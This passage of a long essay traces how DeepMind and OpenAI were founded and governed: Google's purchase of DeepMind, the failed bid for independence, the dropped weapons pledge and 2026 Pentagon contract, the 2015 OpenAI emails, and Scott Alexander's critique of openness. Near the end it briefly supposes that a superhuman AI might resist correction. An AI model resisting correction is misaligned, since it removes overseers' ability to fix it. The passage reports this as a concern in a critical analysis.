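Facebook offered more than Google did, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography. Hassabis talked to Mark Zuckerberg and turned him down because Zuckerberg didn't see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk, who had already invested in DeepMind, also made a bid. He may have helped bring about the sale to Google by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, its co-founder.

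Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but Google could credibly promise him enough computing power, and it looked doubtful that Musk could raise the money. Accounts conflict on whether Google or Musk offered DeepMind more autonomy. The founders passed over the highest bid, so they were evidently not selling only for the money. Their plan required one group to have a long lead, and that group would need computing power to get it.

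Musk's bid was also the closest anyone came to objecting. He often said that he feared a big corporation controlling AI, and he reacted badly when Page called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. His solution was to try to buy DeepMind himself. Like the Singularity Institute in 2010, he disagreed about who should build AGI but did not ask whether a few people could decide that among themselves.

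Google accepted two conditions. It would set up a board to oversee the safety and ethics of DeepMind's work, which Suleyman wanted more than the other leaders did, and it would not use DeepMind's technology for weapons or surveillance. It is unclear whether the second condition also banned other military uses, such as a chatbot that drafts memos for soldiers. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at DeepMind, describes it in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) as a promise that the AI would never serve military or weapons purposes. When an interviewer later put it to Hassabis that the contract had ruled out all military purposes, he didn't dispute it.

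Both conditions were weak because, once the sale was complete, Google owned the company to which it had made the promises. The founders could protest, resign or sue their employer, but DeepMind could not take its technology back and leave. A right to repurchase the company if Google broke its word would have preserved some of the option value that the sale destroyed. The founders evidently had no such right they could use, since they spent the next several years trying to negotiate a way out.

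The board failed first, after a single meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, calls the meeting informal and says the board was "effectively abandoned" afterwards. His short timeline of the laboratory's governance appears in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary from July 2026.

### Project Mario

Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* describes the founders' attempt to regain their independence, code-named Project Mario. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, and much of the story rests on Hassabis's account alone. Hassabis was still running Google's AI laboratory when the book came out, so he had reason to show both that he had fought hard for safety and that he was right to stop fighting.

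The founders proposed a nine-member board on which DeepMind would fill three seats, Alphabet (the parent company Google created for itself in 2015) would fill three, and independent members would hold the other three. If five votes carried a motion, neither side could outvote the other without at least two of the independent members. Either side could therefore have lost a vote on what to do with AGI, even Alphabet as DeepMind's owner. Of everything DeepMind's leaders had proposed up to then, this came closest to giving people outside the company a real share in the decision. Its value would have depended on who chose the independent members and who could dismiss them.

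In 2016 the plan reached a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that lawyers then turn into contracts. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, refused to let DeepMind go. *Book review*, drawing on Mallaby's account, describes real tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017 and presents Pichai as somewhat short-sighted about what AI might become. Google's founders understood this better but were no longer active enough in the company to offset him. DeepMind had agreed to the sale when Page ran Google and now had to bargain with Pichai, a risk in any arrangement that depends on a personal understanding.

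DeepMind's leaders next considered leaving without Google's permission, using $5 billion raised from outside investors. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion. By Schubert and Garfinkel's measure of reversibility, the founding had become much harder to undo since 2011, when a few million dollars would have been enough. The founders now needed nearly eight times what Google had paid for DeepMind, and even with that money they would have had to start again, because the existing work belonged to Google.

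The talks with Google continued. In June 2017, before they had reached a deal with Google, DeepMind's leaders told their staff that the laboratory would become a "global interest company", a business meant to serve the world as well as its owners. In 2018 the two sides signed terms that included $15 billion for DeepMind over ten years.

That is $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's 2014 price. At that rate, the $5 billion from the walkout plan would have lasted about three years and four months, and Hoffman's pledge eight months. The signed terms therefore looked better than the walkout, but they would have left a nominally independent DeepMind relying on Alphabet's money for a decade. It is hard to know in advance how free a board will feel to overrule its only large funder.

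The deal collapsed anyway, despite the signatures. In December 2019 Suleyman announced that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google.

Press reports that predate Mallaby's book support the outline of his account. In *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, Singh (2021) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that DeepMind's managers had been negotiating for more independence. Their options included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by non-profit groups, which may well have been a version of the global interest company. However, in Singh's summary Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, more than a year after Mallaby says they collapsed. Perhaps the negotiations continued at a lower level, or perhaps Google only formally ended them in 2021. Singh also reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work,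 a much larger share than three seats in nine. The claims about the walkout plan and Hoffman's pledge rely most on Mallaby's word.

### What kept DeepMind inside Google

DeepMind failed to leave Google because Google owned its staff contracts and intellectual property and had a commercial interest in AI, and because the founders were reluctant to fight in court. Some of these obstacles were harder to remove than others.

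Google's ownership of DeepMind was the most serious obstacle. It was almost the only reason the walkout failed, because Hoffman and the other investors would have been paying for researchers who might not be free to join and could not bring their code. Researchers could always resign individually, but a laboratory rebuilt that way would have been different and smaller. The founders had created this obstacle when they signed the sale, and after that only Google or a court could remove it.

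The second obstacle was Google's commercial interest. It was why Pichai refused and why the later terms failed, and it blocked every route that required Google's consent. A different chief executive or a worse market for AI could have changed that interest, but it grew. DeepMind's program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and each success of that kind made the laboratory more useful to Google and Google more reluctant to let it go. The founders had assumed they needed to show results to stay ahead of everyone else, but those results weakened their case for leaving.

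Google's ownership comes before its refusal as a reason DeepMind could not leave. A seller can see in the contract that it is giving up ownership, but it can only guess what the buyer will want later. If the buyer then changes its mind, ownership makes the seller's loss permanent. One could still put the refusal first, since ownership would not have mattered if Google had been willing to agree.

The founders' reluctance to sue was the weakest of the three obstacles, and the only one they could have overcome on their own. A lawsuit might have tested whether the 2014 conditions or the 2018 terms bound Google. But term sheets commonly leave both sides free to walk away from the final deal, and suing would have meant fighting the company that paid their staff and ran their computers. A believable threat to sue might have won the founders a better settlement, but I doubt it would have won them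 control of DeepMind.

Even without a theory of AI, a commercial lawyer could have told the founders in 2014 that a buyer would own their work and might later want to make money from it. The founders' bargaining position was also strongest then, with three bidders competing, and they used it to obtain promises about how Google would behave.

### Growing up, or giving up

Hassabis and Suleyman both came to see the negotiations as futile and influence from within Google as their remaining option. Hassabis explained his reasons to Mallaby in a passage of the biography that Turner quotes. He had wanted "trustless" safety arrangements, which would work without anyone having to rely on another person's good intentions, but he decided that this was unrealistic. A governance board, he said, "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and a charter written years in advance would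 probably draw its lines in the wrong places. So he put the same energy into earning Google's trust, which would give him a say when safety questions came up. He saw this change as part of growing up, for himself and perhaps for Suleyman too.

Both of his complaints have some merit. The laboratory's own safety board had met once, and a charter drafted in 2014, before anyone had built a large language model, would surely have missed a lot.

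Turner answers that an executive with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but in private and with worse incentives, because he holds shares, likes his colleagues and has built much of his self-image around the company. Turner also points out that Hassabis concluded trust was better only after he had tried to build a structure that needed less of it and Pichai had refused. That order makes the conclusion suspect, though not necessarily false, because people who lose a negotiation often decide afterwards that they didn't need what they asked for.

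Another criticism is that the mistake came earlier, with the sale itself. *Book review* cites OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that an independent company could have raised enough money, though with difficulty, and *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* treats what later happened to the sale conditions as a warning. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic raised their largest sums after investors had seen what AI could do, while in 2013 one of DeepMind's few willing backers had just dropped out. If DeepMind's founders had refused to sell, they might well have ended up with a smaller laboratory while Google and Facebook hired their staff.

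But the founders probably had options besides selling the whole company or going without the money. A large company can fund a laboratory without owning it, as Google has since done with Anthropic. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* reports that Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and may add $30 billion if Anthropic meets certain targets. It is unknown whether Google would have accepted a minority stake in DeepMind in 2014, but proposing one would have been worthwhile, even at a much lower price, because a laboratory that has sold only a minority stake can still say no to its investor. On the available evidence, selling the whole company with no way back was a worse decision than taking Google's money.

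### The promise about weapons

For some years the weapons condition seemed more effective than the safety board. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the project and published AI principles that ruled out certain applications, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind and its three founders also signed a public pledge that year to take no part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The ban was now public and covered all of Google. Employees had obtained it by protesting, with no contract to rely on, and they are the only party in this account who moved Google by pressure.

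In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind. The merged unit builds Gemini, the AI model that Google sells to all kinds of customers, so it became hard to tell what a promise about DeepMind's technology covered.

Google dropped the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gave all defence personnel access to a Gemini chatbot, and that in March 2026 Google supplied a workforce of three million with AI agents for unclassified work.

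Anthropic lost its place with the Pentagon in February 2026 after it insisted on guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and many at Google wanted their company to take the same position. Turner helped organise a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which drew about 250 signatures. More than 600 employees then wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work, because Google could not find out what the Pentagon did with its models on a classified network. According to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, one DeepMind researcher said that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google wouldn't give in. Google signed a contract for classified work on 27 April, and staff learned of it from news stories they shared in group chats.

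The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". For mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons, the wording is only that the AI "should not be used for" them unless people oversee and control it properly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that such wording expresses a wish and creates no obligation. Google has no right under the agreement to veto the government's lawful decisions, and it must adjust its safety filters on request. By contrast, OpenAI said it kept control of its filters in its own Pentagon deal two months earlier.

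Whether Google broke its 2014 promise depends on what the promise covered. If it covered all military use, Google had broken it by December 2025 at the latest. If it covered only weapons and surveillance, the contract allows the Pentagon to do what the promise forbade, and gives Google no way to tell whether the Pentagon has done so. Asked about this, Hassabis said that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the harms. That describes the principles as they stood after 2025. The 2018 version named things Google would not do, whatever the benefits, and Hassabis had helped to announce the removal of those prohibitions.

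The contract also tested whether people inside Google could influence its decisions. On 1 April Turner sent Hassabis a proposal for two binding limits on military use and a review body to oversee them. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, and by Turner's account they had not done so when Google signed. Hassabis may have argued against the deal in private, but its terms show no sign of it.

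However, somebody inside Google could still stop a project that was plainly about weapons. In February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his limits and that Musk's company xAI would have supplied its models regardless. A refusal by Google might therefore have changed little about what the Pentagon could do, although he thinks a second large company joining Anthropic in refusing would have encouraged others. Even so, the founders had a written promise, a public pledge and the support of hundreds of staff, and it's hard to imagine a safety dispute in which Hassabis would have had more leverage.

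Turner resigned over the contract, and his essay appeared on 15 July. Others followed in the autumn, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in Britain, who left in October. She had complained in April that the company answered employees' worries by asking them to trust the leadership. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left because of current military contracts, not out of fear of an AI apocalypse.

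On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive, which he had held since 2010, and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he wrote to staff that he felt AGI was close and wanted time for the big picture. This explanation may be incomplete, because Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) described a bruising internal fight over defence contracts among the laboratory's troubles. DeepMind had not had a separate chairman before, and it is unclear how much authority the position carries. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai.

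## OpenAI, 2015: how it was decided and who was asked

Musk had tried to buy DeepMind, but it was sold to another buyer in January 2014. Sixteen months later Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to him about starting another laboratory. Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's public replies to it revealed many of their messages, so OpenAI's founding is much better documented than DeepMind's. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, collects a large part of the messages.

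### From a question to a plan

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anything could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked what Musk thought of Y Combinator starting a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he believed could attract many of the top fifty or so people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers could earn as much as at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

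This is the only time anyone in that archive's 2015 emails asks whether the laboratory should exist. By 24 June Altman had a plan. The laboratory's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the safest future was one in which many people held the power of AI. Safety would be a "first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all".

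The two men also talked by phone and in person, so Musk may have raised doubts that he never wrote down. Still, the plan he accepted gave five rich Americans from the technology business the final say on what was good for the world. It included one sensible separation of powers, because Altman thought that whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on the governing board, but he had dropped that idea by November.

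The June message also mentions a "regulation letter", apparently an open letter calling for limits on AI. Altman advised waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way, and then including some thoughts on what constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it by then, and he may have been right. But publishing it first would have opened a public discussion of who should be allowed to build AGI while the founders could still easily change their minds.

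Musk has since given a different account, testifying in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "speciesist" (Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, places that quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he had agreed to Altman's plan. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates it to 2013. An insult in 2013 could help explain both Musk's bid for DeepMind and his support for Altman, but one in July 2015 could only have reinforced his existing decision to back Altman.

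Musk's fear of Page predated OpenAI. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) reports that while DeepMind was for sale, Musk told Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI, during an hour-long Skype call made from an upstairs closet at a party in Los Angeles.

A few weeks after the birthday party, Musk and Altman had dinner with several researchers, including Dario Amodei, in a private room at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Metz and colleagues write that the dinner led to the creation of OpenAI. The emails suggest a slightly different role for the dinner, because Altman and Musk had by then agreed on the mission, the ownership and the size of the first team, but lacked researchers.

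### The meeting at SpaceX

The safety board that Google had promised DeepMind held its only meeting on 14 August 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX.

ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a fuller reprint of the New York Times article, gives the best account of who came. Google sent Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, also attended. DeepMind's founders were there to report on their work.

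The founders said they were pushing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", in which he warned of an explosion of disinformation. He expected AI to replace so many jobs that the public would accuse Google of stealing people's livelihoods, and he argued that Google would have to share its wealth and help provide a basic income for the people it had put out of work. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it took away. The part of the discussion that people later described was mostly about jobs and public anger, with little about losing control of AGI. Musk called the body as a whole "basically bullshit", according to R&D World.

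R&D World puts the meeting before Musk's approach to President Obama in May 2015. The August date is more credible, because the New York Times reporters give the exact day and cite three people familiar with the meeting. If the meeting had happened that early, OpenAI might have been Musk's response to a failed attempt at oversight. But by 14 August he had been committed to Altman's plan for seven weeks.

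In a passage quoted in *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis believed DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they had then used what they heard about its plans "to double-cross him".

In Musk's case the dates support part of this charge. He hosted an oversight meeting for a laboratory he was already planning to compete with, and Hassabis's anger suggests that Musk didn't mention this. Someone with such a conflict of interest would normally declare it or stay away. But Musk can't have got the idea for OpenAI at the meeting, and nothing in the surviving account would have helped a competitor much. He had also invested in DeepMind, so he already knew roughly what it was doing.

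Hoffman's part is harder to judge. Altman didn't mention him in his June plan, though by December Hoffman was helping to fund OpenAI, and Fortune (2015) named him among the entrepreneurs who had started it. He may have come to SpaceX knowing nothing about a new laboratory. Hassabis evidently didn't break with him for good, because Hoffman later backed the plan to walk out of Google.

The meeting was probably the best chance anyone had that year to discuss whether the world needed a second AGI laboratory. The owners and managers of the leading one were there, along with a philosopher of existential risk and Musk, who was planning to compete with it. If Musk had told the others his plan, he would have lost the advantage of surprise and perhaps some recruits. But he would have heard the objections from the people best placed to make them, four months before the launch.

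### The launch and the billion dollars

*All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of the trial exhibits, describes an exchange that October in which Altman suggested that Musk commit an initial $100 million. Altman also proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. The board would start with Altman and Musk, and might add up to three more members over the following year. Musk replied that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that turned out to be heading in the wrong direction.

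By 20 November the plan had moved the second approval needed for a release to the main board, whose first members would be Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google. The three planned to elect two outsiders later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. This was the plan's firmest safeguard, but it covered only release, so the researchers could build whatever they liked without asking anyone. The people who had most wanted to build the technology would also decide whether to release it.

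The non-profit form was less settled than it later seemed. Musk answered Altman that day that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI has since published that sentence as evidence that he questioned the non-profit idea from the beginning. Yet in another November email, which Field also describes, he proposed an independent, purely charitable organisation that would put any surplus into its reserves. He wanted to call it "Freemind", in contrast to what he saw as DeepMind's plan for one system to rule everything.

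Greg Brockman, who was recruiting the team, drafted the announcement. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning "rather than any particular group or company". Musk wanted a version that would also get the public to root for OpenAI. Three days before the launch, he told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent.

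On 22 November 2015, Brockman described OpenAI as a neutral group. It was announced publicly on 11 December. That morning, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI massive counter-offers "to try to kill it", and that DeepMind staff were cornering recruits at the year's main machine learning conference. He suggested raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Google was trying hard to keep Sutskever, but he promised at about midday to join OpenAI. In the afternoon, Musk wrote to congratulate the new team and told them that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

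OpenAI said it was starting with $1 billion in pledges. Altman and Brockman had been thinking of about $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In an email, he proposed announcing $1 billion, added "This is real", and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes the billion as Musk's own commitment, while ABS News Service describes it as a joint pledge by Musk, Hoffman, Thiel and others. Musk's email fits both accounts, since others were to contribute and he was to guarantee the total.

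Most of the announced money never came. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from all other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, is a little under one seventh of the sum announced. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Musk testified to giving about $38 million in donations and rent. He had put the figure at $100 million in a 2023 post on X. The $38 million is less than 4% of the amount he had guaranteed.

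OpenAI's donations therefore came closer to Altman and Brockman's original figure than to Musk's. Musk's larger figure helped with recruiting, because people turning down Google had to believe that the laboratory would last. But it also gave Google and Facebook reason to expect a competitor several times larger than the one that existed.

### The case for a second laboratory

The founders never set out their reasoning in one place in the emails, but it is easy to piece together. The argument starts from the belief that nobody can stop AGI. If nobody else acts, Google will build it first, probably through DeepMind, giving enormous power to a few people who don't take the danger seriously enough. A non-profit with no duty to make money, which spreads the technology widely, would use it more safely, so it would be better if the non-profit got there first.

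Altman gave no argument for the claim that AGI is unstoppable, though he said he had thought about it a lot. Even if he was right, the claim supports less than he seems to have assumed, because people might still be able to delay AGI, and a few years' delay could be worth a great deal to those who want time for safety research. Someone deciding whether to found a laboratory this year also has a narrower question to answer than Altman's, which is whether a rival will take an unbeatable lead while the founder waits and consults others.

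In February 2016 Musk gave a rough estimate that DeepMind's chance of creating a true thinking machine within two or three years was probably above 10% but might not be above 50%. In the earlier example of a group that can found a laboratory now or wait a year, 10% over three years means a chance of about 3.5% each year that a rival succeeds. If the harm from letting a bad laboratory run is set at 10, founding at once is then better only if the loss from closing it would be below about 3. At 50% over three years, the limit is about 5.6.

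Those payoffs are invented, and a rival could gain a decisive lead well before it finishes AGI, which would strengthen the case for moving quickly. But even with Musk's higher figure, the founders needed to be fairly confident that they could close OpenAI in time if it went wrong. Sutskever, who knew the technology far better than Musk, wrote back the next morning that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. If he was right, the founders had time to consult people.

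The founders had better evidence that Google was ahead. Musk said in court that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He was exaggerating, but not wildly. PC Gamer quotes pre-trial testimony in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015.

It is much less clear that Google's lead made DeepMind dangerous enough to justify a competitor. Musk treated Page's opinions and Hassabis's plans as a single threat, and in February 2016 he wrote of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That description was partly fair, since Hassabis did believe in one project far ahead of all the others. But Hassabis had also demanded outside oversight of his laboratory and would soon spend years trying to get it out of Google's control. Anyone whose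 main fear was Page could have considered helping DeepMind to leave Google, but nobody mentions that possibility in the 2015 emails.

In March 2016, Brockman gave the clearest defence of spreading AI widely when he drafted answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*. If there are many agents with about the same capabilities, he wrote, they could keep any one bad actor in check. The argument holds only if the agents stay roughly equal and defending against an attack is about as easy as carrying one out. Brockman added that OpenAI didn't claim to have all the answers. He and Altman never intended to publish everything regardless of risk, and Altman's June 2015 plan had left open which work to share. Critics attacked the case for openness within a week of the launch.

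Altman and Musk discussed the advantages of a non-profit even less. Altman thought that paying researchers partly in Y Combinator shares would reduce conflicts of interest, because the shares' value wouldn't depend on what the researchers built. Musk objected that the shares would muddy the researchers' incentives. Neither asked whether a charity could afford to stay at the front of the field, although Musk had just pointed out how much Google and Facebook were spending.

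The founders wanted Google to have a competitor, but the 2015 emails contain nothing about how Google would respond to one. This is the weakest point in their reasoning, and they don't seem to have noticed it. A competitor might make Google more careful, or it might make Google hurry. If Google hurried, it would still be building AGI, but there would be less time to make it safe. The founders foresaw a fight over staff because it had started before the launch, but they had no comparable discussion of a race to build the technology itself.

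### Whom the founders asked

Altman asked one person, Musk, whether the laboratory was a good idea. Musk had recently lost DeepMind to Google and already believed that Page should not control AI. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, Altman consulted someone whose errors were likely to be the same as his own. He would have learned more from someone who feared AI as much as he did but had no grievance against Google.

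Most of the other people in the emails were possible donors or directors. In October Altman hoped to have Gates "locked down next week", and he expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. It is unclear whether Omidyar and Moskovitz knew that Altman had listed them for the governing board. Potential donors' reasons for declining are sometimes informative, but a refusal from someone because he owns a competing laboratory is not evidence of whether founding another is wise.

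The researchers at the Rosewood dinner could have influenced how OpenAI worked, and some of them may have argued about whether it should exist. Those who opposed its creation would have had difficulty influencing the founders, because Altman and Musk were looking for staff. A researcher who thought the laboratory was a mistake could decline to join, and the founders would approach someone else. Amodei attended the dinner but didn't join until the following year. DeepMind had sorted applicants in much the same way in its job interviews.

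Before there was a plan to discuss, some of the founders had met the people who had studied those dangers longest. In January 2015, Musk, Hassabis, Bostrom and many others attended a conference in Puerto Rico organized by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. This was more than four months before Altman's first message, so nothing the participants agreed on can count as advice about OpenAI. Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and both reportedly met him in 2015.

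Reading an author's work is a poor substitute for asking him about a particular plan, and none of the 2015 messages in *OpenAI Email Archives* mentions Bostrom, Yudkowsky or MIRI. The founders may have spoken to them without writing about it, but if so, the advice didn't change the plan in a way that Altman or Musk thought worth mentioning to the other.

DeepMind had the most to say against a second laboratory, but its leaders seem to have learned of OpenAI too late to do more than make offers to its staff. Hassabis sent Musk his objections to OpenAI's approach on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch.

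According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears about AI. He was warning about AI in general, not asking whether a private group should build it. Altman had promised in his first message that the laboratory would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it, but hardly any regulation existed, and he had advised holding back the letter that asked for some.

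### Safety, rivalry and ambition

Each side attacked the other's motives when Musk's lawsuit came to trial in the spring of 2026. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves through OpenAI's for-profit company, while OpenAI's lawyers said Musk was acting out of sour grapes and wanted to damage a competitor. Musk testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't settle who was right about 2015.

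Testimony from business rivals about their intentions eleven years earlier is weak evidence. The emails are better evidence, but they are biased too, because Altman was writing to a possible funder who was known to fear Google. He had a reason to put that fear first whether or not it was his own main concern.

Safety was clearly a real motive for Musk. In November 2015 he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief", and he offered whatever time was useful, even if that left less for SpaceX and Tesla. In April 2016 he asked Nvidia's chief executive for an early supercomputer, describing OpenAI as developing safe AGI and "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". Mallaby, who is not a Musk partisan, told Mounk that the early discussions with Altman were "like a competitive safety thing".

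Some of the researchers also gave up a lot of money. According to Brockman's notes from February 2016, the founding team's salary was $275,000 plus Y Combinator shares. Facebook had verbally offered one member, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. Others gave up little or nothing; DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000. A researcher might accept lower pay for the sake of safety, or simply for the chance to work with the best people on the most interesting problem.

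The emails show Musk's rivalry with DeepMind just as plainly. He told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would "get whipped" without the best people in the world. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as saying that Musk was still bitter a year after DeepMind rejected his bid.

Altman's ambitions are harder to determine. He wanted to create the first general AI, and he gave himself a seat on every version of the board. By 2017 Brockman and Sutskever, who worked with him every day, were unsure enough to ask him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

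Mixed motives make the unilateralist's curse worse and weaken its remedies, which are designed for altruists and work by correcting their estimates of the value of acting. A founder can pool opinions with others or require a higher estimate before acting, but neither step makes him less eager to beat a rival.

In the earlier example of five parties, the stricter bar cut the chance of the bad act to 16%. If each party also gains half a unit privately, and counts that gain when checking whether the act clears the bar, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to about 38%.

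A grudge can also directly distort someone's estimate of a danger, which a wish for money need not do. The public case for OpenAI depended on how bad it would be for Google to build AGI first, and to estimate that, Musk had to judge a former friend who had insulted him and a laboratory that had turned him down. He may have been right about both, but he was in a poor position to tell how much of his fear came from the evidence and how much from the quarrel. Asking someone with no part in the quarrel would have been an easy way to check.

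## Objections to OpenAI in its first two years

OpenAI's founders kept their planning emails private for years, so the first critics had to go by what they said in public. On launch day Altman told the journalist Steven Levy, in an interview for the online magazine Backchannel, that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who often writes about AI on his blog, replied on 17 December 2015, six days after the launch, with *Should AI Be Open?*

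### A bomb that anyone could build

Alexander began with an invented history. In 1920 some rich and clever people worry that the first country to build an atomic bomb will rule the world. They start a research programme and at first find that a bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one country to control. Their physicists then find a design that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, but building it slightly wrong blows up half the planet. The group sends instructions to every household so that nobody can monopolise the bomb, and within a week people's mistakes have destroyed the whole planet.

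He thought OpenAI's founders were making the same mistake by worrying about who would control AI rather than whether anyone would. He described a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and skips the tests to go faster. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him a lead. If he publishes his results, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral can run the program while Dr. Good is still testing it.

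Alexander wrote that under full openness, the most careless person in the world sets the pace. The unilateralist's curse works in much the same way, but with the most optimistic person instead of the most careless. But Alexander applied his point to people who might download OpenAI's work, not to the few who had just decided to publish it.

His argument depends on two conditions. One is a "hard takeoff", a jump from feeble to superhuman AI too quick for anyone to react to. His example is a program as clever as a cow on 1 January that has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, by 1 February. He thought such a jump plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to humans with nuclear weapons. He also thought that once researchers had the basic principles, the remaining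 work might mostly be simulating more neurons.

The other condition is that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Programs rarely work as intended the first time. Even after years of work by excellent engineers, Google Maps occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google can correct such errors, but an AI smarter than its makers might resist correction, and tests on an AI about as intelligent as a cow might reveal little about a superhuman one.

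Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if progress was slow, because there would then be many AIs of roughly equal strength and time to adjust them. But he thought the benefit would be small even then, since governments break up monopolies and people can copy software almost for free. He also thought that if AI advanced suddenly but remained controllable, publishing the research would give enormous power to whoever wanted to misuse it.

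He didn't need to be sure of a hard takeoff, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose extinction is a hundred times as bad as one company monopolising AI. Suppose also that openness would certainly cause extinction if both of his conditions held, and would certainly prevent the monopoly otherwise. Openness then does more good than harm only if the chance that both conditions hold is below about 1%. If openness would add only ten percentage points to the chance of extinction in the dangerous case, perhaps because Dr. Amoral would probably have found the same methods anyway, the limit rises to about 9%. A defender of OpenAI therefore had to argue either that the dangerous case was very unlikely or that publishing would make little difference in that case.

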